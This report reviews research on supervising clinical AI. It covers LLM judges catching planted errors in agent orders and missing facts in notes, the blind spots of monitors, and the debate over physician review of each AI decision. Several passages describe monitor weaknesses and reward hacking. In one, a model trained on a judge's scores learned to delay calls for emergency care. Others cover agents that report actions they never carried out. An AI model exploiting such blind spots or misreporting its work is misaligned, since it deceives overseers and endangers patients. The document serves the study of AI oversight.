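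ClinGuard keeps its rules out of this process. People write and update them, and each change must pass tests on stored cases before it takes effect. ClinGuard also triggers a review if it starts approving every proposal when the policy hasn't recently changed, because the agent may have learned to satisfy the rules without doing the work properly.

Testing a supervisor with planted errors takes less work than auditing thousands of decisions it passed. With about 85 planted errors, testers have an 80% chance of distinguishing a sensitivity of 80% from one of 90%. They can run the test on a copy of the system after every update, with no risk to patients. But the test covers only the kinds of error that testers thought to plant, so it can't replace random audits.

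## Experiments on whether AI supervisors catch clinical errors

The 90% sensitivity in the heart-failure example was an assumption. In experiments with real LLM judges, the share of errors caught has ranged from almost none to all, depending on the kind of error, the information the judge received and the wording of its instructions.

### Planted errors in an agent's orders

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) describes the experiment closest to supervising a prescribing agent. It used MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system in which AI agents look up results and place orders for 100 de-identified patients. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with a single planted error, such as ordering ten times the right dose of potassium or skipping the blood test that should come before the order. Six open-weight LLMs (models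 that anyone can download) then judged every run and every copy separately.

Ghafouri scored judges by subtracting the share of correct runs that a judge flagged from the share of faulty copies it flagged. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that flags everything scores 0, even though it catches every error. The average score depended mainly on what information the judges had access to.

| What the judges saw | Score when the error left the final answer unchanged | Score when the error changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
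|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A judge that sees only the final answer can't notice a skipped blood test that the answer doesn't mention. But the judges did no better when the error changed the answer, presumably because they had nothing to compare it with. Giving them the record solved most of this problem and cut false alarms from 39% to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning gave no overall benefit and made the judges worse at noticing that the agent had misreported a laboratory value. Perhaps judges overlook the figures when an explanation sounds confident. Ghafouri read 40 of the judges' explanations for "safe" verdicts. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the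 record but passed the run anyway.

Ghafouri also wrote a rule-based checker that verifies details such as the patient's identity, the dose and whether the agent looked up the required test. The next table compares this checker with the majority vote of the six judges when they had access to everything, including the agent's reasoning.

| Planted error | Number | Caught by the rules | Caught by the judges' majority |
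|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order that ignores a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Laboratory value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never carried out | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
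| All | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The rule-based checker and the judges complemented each other well. The judges caught every wrong code, all of which the checker missed, but did worst on misreported values, where the checker did twice as well. Together they caught 97% of the errors. About 96% would be expected if their misses were independent, so the two methods seem to share few misses. The dozen or so errors that got past both must have been misreported values, the only category in which both methods missed any.

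The test that produced the 97% could not measure false alarms, because Ghafouri included a correct run only if it had already passed the checker. Ghafouri also chose the errors and the rules, and an agent in real use will make errors that no rule anticipates. However, the six judges are weaker than the best current models, and stronger judges might catch more of the misreported values.

### Facts missing from a clinical note

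LLM judges are much worse at detecting missing information than added or altered information. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations. They listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note to include them, and then removed one fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. In other notes they added or altered something. This produced 500 pairs of notes, each pair differing by one known error.

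Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices: whether to check accuracy alone or completeness as well, whether to answer yes or no or give a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. The designs rated the flawed note below its intact version 79–94% of the time when facts had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when facts were missing. Guessing would give 50%. The judge that Fox and colleagues use in their own production work scored 89% and 52%, respectively.

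The task is even harder in a hospital, which has only one version of each note. Two of the designs flagged 40–42% of notes with a missing fact, but also flagged 32% of complete notes.

Fox and colleagues think judges miss omissions because the question "Is anything missing?" gives them nothing to look for. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then searched the note for each one. The most sensitive version caught 37% of the omissions and flagged 6% of complete notes. A supervisor that misses so many omissions can't replace a careful reader.

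The test conditions may explain some of the weakness. The eight designs ran without extended reasoning, to match the cost of routine use. When Fox and colleagues let the model reason at length, one prompt's score on the paired notes rose from 55% to 67%. But judges from another model family, which did reason, still scored only 55–68% on missing facts, compared with 95–96% on added or altered facts.

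Omissions can be the most dangerous errors. *Don't ignore omissions* (Reiter, 2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues (2025) of LLM recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases, the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and about three-quarters of these were omissions. A list of facts from the transcript can't show that the agent failed to ask a question, such as one about salt substitutes.

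### Unsafe answers that judges passed

In *Large language models as judges for clinical generative AI evaluation*, Gershon and colleagues (2026) compared language-model judges with physicians in rating answers from a pediatric decision-support system. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the judges agreed with the physicians when they rated safety on a graded scale. But when the prompt asked for a pass or a fail, the judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. This suggests that a judge can rank answers by safety and still set the pass threshold too low to stop most unsafe ones.

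AI judges can miss clinical errors even when they are given the correct diagnosis. In *CLEXEVAL*, Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026) collected 142 responses that physicians had scored as clear failures on rare-disease cases. They gave four AI judges the full case, the scoring criteria and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of the failures, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medically trained model that had written some of the responses, passed every one it scored. All four judges were small or old models, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current ones.

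Medical training did not help in Ghafouri's experiment either. MedGemma, the medically trained version of the general model Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested newer commercial models. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the last message in 50 health conversations, so that a safe reply would admit the gap or ask about it. Four models replied and then judged all the replies. Clinicians who could not see the judges' verdicts assessed a sample of 50 replies. The judges approved 66–84% of the sample, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52%.

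The other clinician approved 70%, and only one judge was clearly more lenient than that. Whether LLM judges are too lenient therefore depends partly on which clinician sets the standard. The deletions were also crude, and some of the shortened messages could still be answered.

Results also depended on which company made the judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them as overconfident on average. Afrasyab estimates that part of this gap exists because GPT-5.5 is lenient towards all models, but some favouritism towards models from the same company seems to remain.

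### How 90% agreement can hide every failure

Developers often report how frequently a judge agrees with clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues use a constructed example of 100 notes, some of which are unsafe because they omit an instruction to seek emergency care. In both rows of the table, the judge and the clinicians disagree on ten notes.

| | Unsafe notes | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Agreement | Sensitivity |
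|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes are common | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90% |
| Unsafe notes are rare | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0% |

In the lower row, agreement is high only because everyone agrees that 90 of the notes are safe. A judge that passed every note without reading it would reach even higher agreement, at 95%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.80 in the upper row and slightly below zero in the lower one.

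Any clinical AI fit for use rarely makes serious errors, so only the lower row resembles practice. The same objection applies to Utah's benchmark, which measures how often physicians agree with the AI. Readers need to know how many cases were unsafe and how many of those were caught.

### Strict judges and their false alarms

An AI judge can also flag too many safe answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, to flag overconfident answers to clinical questions. Physicians reviewed 120 of the answers and considered eight unsafe. The judge flagged all eight, but also about 45 that the physicians considered safe. Its sensitivity was 100%, and its positive predictive value (the share of flagged answers that were unsafe) was 15%.

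Eight unsafe answers are too few to establish that a judge misses none, so Afrasyab assembled another set with a higher proportion of unsafe answers. The judge caught all six unsafe answers in this set, but its true sensitivity could still be as low as 61%. Its specificity in this set was 55%.

At that specificity, a supervisor checking 10,000 decisions with 100 serious errors would raise 4,455 false alarms, compared with 495 in the earlier example. Clinicians would have to review nearly half of all decisions, so the AI would save them much less work than its developer hoped.

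The wording of the instructions can greatly change how many suspected errors a judge confirms. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of note-writing systems, an AI model searched 565 notes for possible errors, and a judge reviewed 1,295 of the suspected errors. The judge confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction to reject any that the judge could defensibly reject, and 79.0% under a new, lenient instruction to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The change raised the share of notes with at least one confirmed error from 28% to 97%.

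Changing the model had a smaller effect. Under the strict instruction, a judge model from another company confirmed 17.8% of the suspected errors and found at least one error in 55% of the notes.

Neither instruction gives the true error rate. Two clinicians reviewed 13 suspected errors that the strict judges had rated important but rejected, and considered all 13 real, which suggests that the judges' standard was too strict. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in these reviews, so they may have been inclined to accept almost any item they were shown. Choosing an instruction is much like choosing the alarm level on a CUSUM chart, because a hospital must trade false alarms against missed problems.

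### Panels of judges and their shared errors

Adding judges helps less than the calculation for independent supervisors suggested. In Ghafouri's experiment, the best single judge scored 0.81 and all six together scored about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the panels in Gershon and colleagues' study agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians.

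LLM judges seem to do better on summaries of medical records. HealthManagement.org's *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries* describes research by Croxford and colleagues (2025) and recommends using judges to decide which summaries experts should review first. But several judges working together did not outperform the best single judge.

Afrasyab's study of missing information allows a direct estimate of how often the judges made the same errors. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 sampled replies, of which the four judges wrongly approved 17, 16, 12 and 9 respectively. If their errors were independent, all four would have approved about two of the 24, but all four approved eight. The strictest judge alone missed nine, so adding the other three would have prevented one more miss.

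The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judges had approved, so unanimous approval was weak reassurance. However, the sample is small, and the more lenient clinician would have approved some of the replies the stricter one rejected.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), a larger study outside medicine, supports the same conclusion. It compared 42 LLM judges with human raters on two sets of tasks in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as humans did, but they agreed with humans only 58–66% as much as humans agreed with one another. Combining judges moved the scores toward the judges' shared preferences, which differed from the humans'. Most of the gap in agreement disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

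The main evidence for using several models comes from Tiered Agentic Oversight, the design that imitates a hospital hierarchy. Kim and colleagues report that it outperformed single agents and conventional oversight on five healthcare safety benchmarks. These benchmarks compare the system's own assessments with reference answers, so they don't measure how many of another agent's errors it would catch. In a study with clinicians, feedback from doctors raised the system's performance on medical triage from 40% to 60% without making correct assessments wrong. This is encouraging for a system that works with doctors, but the system got most cases wrong without their help, which is a reason to keep them involved.

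### Why the results differ so much

The next table puts the main experiments on the same scale. The figures for the first Afrasyab row treat the stricter clinician as correct.

| Experiment | Errors to find | Share of test cases with an error | Errors caught | Correct cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri, average judge with full access | Wrong or missing actions | 68% | 84% | 6% |
| Fox and colleagues, general question | Missing facts | 72% | 42% | 32% |
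| Fox and colleagues, fact by fact | Missing facts | 72% | 37% | 6% |
| Afrasyab, missing information | Overconfident replies | 48% | 29–63% | 4–8% |
| Afrasyab, strict judge | Overconfident answers | 9% | 100% | 45% |
| Ajmal and colleagues | Failed clinical reasoning | 100% | 0–52% | None tested |

The judges did best where they could compare a specific action with a specific entry in the record. Two clinicians can disagree about whether a reply is overconfident, but not about whether an order uses milligrams or milliequivalents. The scribe audit found a similar pattern within a single task. Its strict panel confirmed 32% of suspected errors in doses and measurements, but only 6% of suspected omissions.

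A fixed rule is usually the better choice when it can settle the question. Ghafouri's checker caught every order that ignored a laboratory result, while the judges' majority vote missed 15% of them.

The two Afrasyab rows show seemingly opposite results for similar faults, and the judge's threshold probably explains much of the difference. Claude Sonnet 5, a judge from another company, rescored 3,534 answers from the study that used the strict judge, GPT-5.4-nano. Sonnet rated 1,147 answers safe that GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe, while the reverse happened only 15 times. Clinicians reviewed 46 of these disputed answers and agreed with Sonnet on all 46.

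Errors were far more common in most of the test sets than they would be in a hospital. This doesn't necessarily change a judge's sensitivity, but it makes its alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. Ghafouri calculates that 63% of the strongest judge's alarms would be real if 5% of runs contained an error, but only 25% would be if 1% did.

### Tests without patients

Nearly all these experiments used constructed or stored cases. MedAgentBench acknowledges an order without saving it, and Ghafouri assigned each error's severity by rule, without clinician review. Many consultations in Fox and colleagues' research used actors or scripts. These methods let researchers know exactly where an error is, which is difficult in real records, but they can't show how often a supervised agent would harm someone or whether a clinician would respond to the alarm in time.

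Planted errors may also differ from those agents make on their own. Before planting any errors, Ghafouri ran two agents on the tasks 1,260 times, and a quarter of the runs broke at least one of the checker's rules. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions that the agent reported but never submitted. In nine runs, the agent correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory value that justified the decision, so the error was not visible in the result. Testing a supervisor on errors like these would give a hospital a better idea of what to expect. The shadow-mode deployments planned for ADVOCATE could collect such errors from real patients' records.

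*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that 13 of them had no validation by human experts, and that the others used a median of three. Three experts may be enough to find a wrong dose, but they are too few to represent the range of opinion on whether a reply is cautious enough, given how much Afrasyab's two clinicians disagreed.

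### Choosing a system by its judge's scores

A judge's failure to detect certain kinds of error becomes more harmful when developers use its scores to improve the clinical AI. Suppose a judge detects wrong doses but not omissions. Version A of a clinical AI makes 20 dosing errors and 10 omissions in every 1,000 cases, and version B makes 5 dosing errors and 40 omissions. The judge counts 20 errors for version A and 5 for version B, so the developer releases version B, although the total has risen from 30 to 45. If the developer repeats this with each update, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones the judge can't detect, while the clinical AI's scores keep improving.

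Training an AI on a judge's scores gives it many chances to exploit the judge's weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers or for agreeing with the user. Trying many prompts and keeping the one with the highest score has the same effect without retraining, though it gives the AI far fewer chances.

Abou Mrad and colleagues describe two studies in which training a model on a judge's scores made its answers worse by other measures. In one, judges that used a list of criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without the list rated its answers lower for factual correctness. In the other, the reward added up points for separate items of advice, and the model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when scored on physicians' criteria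 that the training had not used. Neither study measured harm to patients.

Afrasyab tested a prompt that told models to list missing evidence and avoid firm conclusions without it. The prompt reduced the share of answers that a strict LLM judge flagged as overconfident from 49% to 25%, but Claude Sonnet 5 measured a benefit about half as large on the same answers. On cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80% to 50%. The drop ranged from 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another LLM judge scored the diagnoses, so these figures need checking too, but a developer who looked only at the overconfidence score would have missed the drop in correct diagnoses.

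Abou Mrad and colleagues propose testing each judge-driven change independently of the judge. The developer would compare the new version with the one it replaces on a sealed set of cases not used in development. The assessors would have had no role in building the judge or choosing the version, and would not know which version produced each answer or how the judge had scored it. The developer would set success criteria in advance and separately examine harms and results for particular groups of patients. A minor, reversible change might need only this comparison and a monitored release. A change that affects many patients and is hard to reverse would also need testing in the clinic.

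If a developer claims that a judge's labels can replace clinicians' labels in training, Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for a stricter comparison. It would use two models that differ only in whether they learned from the judge's labels or the clinicians'.

Distinguishing error rates of 2% and 4% took about 1,140 cases per group in the earlier calculation. At five minutes a case, clinicians would need about 190 hours to compare two versions on that scale, although using the same cases for both versions could reduce the number needed. Once results from the sealed cases guide a revision, those cases become part of development, and the developer needs a fresh set to test the next version.

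## Studies of what is gained and lost when a clinician reviews each case

Both AI judges and clinicians miss errors and raise false alarms. A health system that stops having clinicians review each case loses only as much protection as that review provided. The case for autonomy therefore depends partly on how many of an AI's errors clinicians catch, and how often they change a correct decision to a wrong one.

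### The argument that human review makes good AI worse

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue against per-case review. They argue that once AI alone consistently beats clinicians alone at a task, it also beats the two working together, so a human who corrects the AI is likely to make care worse.

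The argument starts from the claim that AI already equals or beats physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) lists some of the evidence. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, although the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The insulin trial on the list is more persuasive because it involved real patients. People with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard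 care.

A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments on humans working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding the AI improved results where humans alone did better than the AI, but adding a human lowered performance where the AI alone did better. Emanuel and his co-authors attribute this drop partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override a machine's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and it is strongest in highly trained experts.

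Two of the four authors could profit from the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, whose model supplies some of the evidence. According to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Neal Khosla has written that Curai's founding mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. These interests are a reason to check how the authors chose their studies, though they don't make the argument wrong.

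The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies did not come from real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". Emanuel largely concedes this. He told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical situations, and that the rest did not because rules on regulation, liability and payment were lacking. The article also cites studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, for example on cases with atypical features.

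Sumant Ranji objects that even real-world studies can measure the wrong thing. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he points out that most of them score steps in care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline. A randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics found that an LLM adviser improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed.

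Physicians' organisations rejected the conclusion. John Whyte of the American Medical Association, quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. The survey is good evidence of what physicians will accept, but it can't show whether their review improves care. Not all physicians dismiss the argument, though. Vinay Prasad considers it "absolutely possible" that a doctor with AI does worse than AI alone.

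### The break-even condition

Whether review helps depends on three quantities: the AI's error rate (*e*), the share of its errors that the reviewer catches (*c*), and the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides (*f*). Out of every decision the AI makes, review removes *e* × *c* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones. It reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

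Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 1%, and clinicians catch half of its errors. They correct 50 of the 100 errors. If they also override 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they add 198 errors, so the total rises from 100 to 248. Their review reduces the total only if *f*, the share of correct decisions they override, is below about 0.5%. The next table shows how this limit changes with the AI's error rate when clinicians catch half of the errors.

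| AI's error rate | Highest rate of wrong overrides at which review breaks even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5%, or 1 correct output in 8 |
| 5% | 2.6%, or 1 in 38 |
| 1% | 0.5%, or 1 in 198 |
| 0.1% | 0.05%, or 1 in about 2,000 |

The last row is the case Emanuel describes to Southwick, in which doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time are more likely to introduce an error than find one. His conclusion follows if doctors keep overriding the AI at the same rate even as it improves, but review can still help if they learn to trust a better AI and override it less. So the dispute is largely about *f*, which few studies report.

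The condition also treats all errors as equally bad. For the lisinopril renewal, a missed potassium problem could kill the patient, while an unnecessary hold means a phone call and perhaps a day's delay. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary hold, clinicians can hold up to 10% of the correct renewals and still reduce harm overall, even though they are wrong far more often than the software. The weighting is reversed in Toro-Tobon's example of the thyroid nodule, where wrongly overriding the AI may delay treatment for cancer, while catching a false alarm only spares the patient a biopsy. If the delay is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, the limit on wrong overrides falls from 0.5% to 0.05%.

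An error rate of 1% is also optimistic for difficult cases. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, cite updated results from NOHARM, a test of medical advice on 100 clinical cases. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 24.5% of responses had the potential for severe harm. At 8.9%, a reviewer who catches half of these responses breaks even if they wrongly override 4.9% of the others, counting all errors as equally severe. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, is no longer the newest, so current rates may be lower. Still, an AI that is safe enough to renew prescriptions without review may need a reviewer when it gives advice on difficult cases like these.

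### Clinicians alone, AI alone and both together

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the randomised trial, published in 2024, that began the modern debate. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them could use an LLM in addition to their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that chance could explain. The LLM by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, yet access to it gave physicians almost no benefit.

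A later trial on managing patients had more favorable results for physicians working with an LLM. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that LLM assistance significantly improved physicians' decisions, though physicians using the LLM still did no better than the LLM alone.

Training and software design can raise the benefit. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested a version of GPT customised to collaborate. It displayed its assessment beside the clinician's and critiqued both. Compared with clinicians using conventional resources, those who saw the AI's assessment before giving their own scored 9.9 percentage points higher, and those who gave their own first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance.

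Radiologists have shown the same reluctance to use good advice. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI model outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy and 90% on another, yet seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. They gave the AI too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls automation neglect. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain. He therefore proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This would remove many wrong overrides, but it depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong.

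AI and a physician together sometimes do better than either alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. They rated AI drafts revised by a physician higher than texts written by AI or a physician alone. A much smaller comparison, *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, found no significant difference between AI alone and AI with a physician.

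| Task | Clinicians alone | Both together | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases (median score) | 74% | 76% | 16 points above clinicians alone |
| Explaining end-of-life care (estimated share of high ratings) | 65% | 85% | 53% |
| Five cases in traditional Chinese medicine (mean score) | 29.0 | 33.6 | 33.8 |

The AI was, if anything, weaker than the clinicians in the second row and stronger in the other two, which fits the pattern in the 106 experiments. Medical Economics also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises what appears to be the same review, and adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Approving an AI's finished decision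 is a hand-off of this kind.

In most of these trials, however, physicians did the work themselves and could consult an AI. This is A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, whereas per-case review is A2. A physician who fails to improve a diagnosis with an LLM's help might still notice that a prescription is for the wrong patient. The trials also used written cases, which gave the clinician and the AI the same information. In a clinic, the doctor can examine the patient, and some of the most valuable corrections come from facts the AI never had.

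### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious the image looks, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

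The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last column combines them in the proportions of those 40 mammograms, to compare readers with someone who accepted every suggestion.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
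| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Accepting every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists more than half of the time, and readers also rejected about one in five correct suggestions. Although the "AI" was wrong in 30% of cases, inexperienced readers would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They caught 20% of the errors, which raised their accuracy by about 6 percentage points, but they also rejected 20% of the correct suggestions, which lowered it by about 14. Only the very experienced readers were more accurate than the suggestions, and the difference was slight.

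These rates don't carry over directly to a hospital, because the AI was fictional and its errors were much more common than in any product fit for use. A one-grade BI-RADS disagreement may also make no difference to the patient. Rarer errors could change both rates, because readers might override a reliable AI less often but might also stop looking for its mistakes.

Later work also finds that AI advice can both help and harm clinicians' decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice increased their chance of a right decision tenfold (presumably this refers to the odds, since a probability has little room to rise that much). Wrong advice lowered their accuracy well below what they achieved unaided. Non-specialists, junior trainees and people who found the advice hard to verify agreed with wrong advice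 more often. Explanations from the AI did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, also reports a sign of overreliance when the AI makes spoken suggestions during a consultation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that chatbots may make automation bias worse, because fluent language can convey more confidence than the answer deserves, but it found no study that tested this directly. In Ghafouri's experiment, LLM judges became worse at noticing a misreported laboratory value when they could read the agent's reasoning, so persuasive explanations may mislead both human and LLM reviewers.

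A clinician with algorithm aversion overrides too many correct outputs, which can make the clinician and AI together perform worse than the AI alone. This supports the JAMA article's claim that review does damage. A clinician with automation bias approves nearly everything, so the two together perform about as well as the AI alone. This supports only the weaker claim that review takes clinicians' time and adds little. Automation bias can also inflate the agreement rate that Utah uses as a benchmark.

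W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks most clinicians lack the time or expertise to check medical AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he would give reviewers clear, limited roles in the short term. For a renewal, the clinician might have to open the laboratory record and enter the date of the last potassium test before approving. This would probably catch more errors than asking whether the renewal looks safe.

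### Loss of skill

Review can also weaken over time if clinicians who rely on an AI lose the skill they need to check it. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented endoscopists losing proficiency when exposed to AI assistance.

If a reviewer's catch rate falls from 50% to 30% while the AI's error rate stays at 1%, the limit on wrong overrides falls from 0.5% to 0.3%. The JAMA article cites the loss of skill as a reason to expect the gap between AI and physicians to widen. But colonoscopy is a manual and visual task that doctors perform many times a week, so a loss of skill there doesn't show how fast doctors would lose the ability to judge a blood-pressure prescription.

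Removing per-case review wouldn't preserve these skills. Clinicians who no longer see routine renewals get even less practice, yet in a monitored system they still have to audit samples, take escalated cases and step in when the AI goes offline. Emanuel himself told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can manage without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks.

### Physicians who approved an AI's plans

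The Google study *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing per-case review. The researchers built g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. It interviews a patient by text without giving personal medical advice, then writes a note with a diagnosis, a plan and a draft message. A physician later reads and edits all this, and decides whether to send the message or see the patient.

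Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. An early-career physician and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant also handled each scenario under the same restrictions. Twenty experienced physicians acted as reviewers without knowing who had done the interview, and other physicians rated the notes before and after editing.

The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. By an automatic rating, g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, so there was room for improvement. The same reviewers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios, and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. So they could find mistakes, but they were better at finding them in weaker work. The pattern was less pronounced for treatment plans.

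This is the best support for the JAMA article's claim from a design where nothing reached the patient without approval. Some of the damage may be superficial, though, because reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its list of diagnoses, and raters may have given the shorter versions lower scores. The reviewers had never worked this way in practice, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities.

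Review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. Even if review adds little accuracy, a health system with too few doctors might accept it as a way to see more patients while keeping someone accountable for each.

The reviewers also depended on what g-AMIE had asked. Each scenario had ten warning signs that a good interview should cover, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them on average, more than the early-career physicians or the other clinicians did. A second AI model checked every message for forbidden advice before the patient saw it, but raters still found such advice in 6 of the 60 consultations.

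### AMIE with real patients

AMIE has since interviewed real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. The Lancet published the results in October 2026, as one of the study's leaders announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

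Of 114 patients who began a text chat with AMIE, 100 finished it, and 98 of those then saw a clinician, all within five days. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss. The clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, but only the researchers saw it.

Supervision was much stricter than in ordinary per-case review. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had instructions to stop it in any of four situations:

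- an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else
- serious distress caused by the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to end the session

Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

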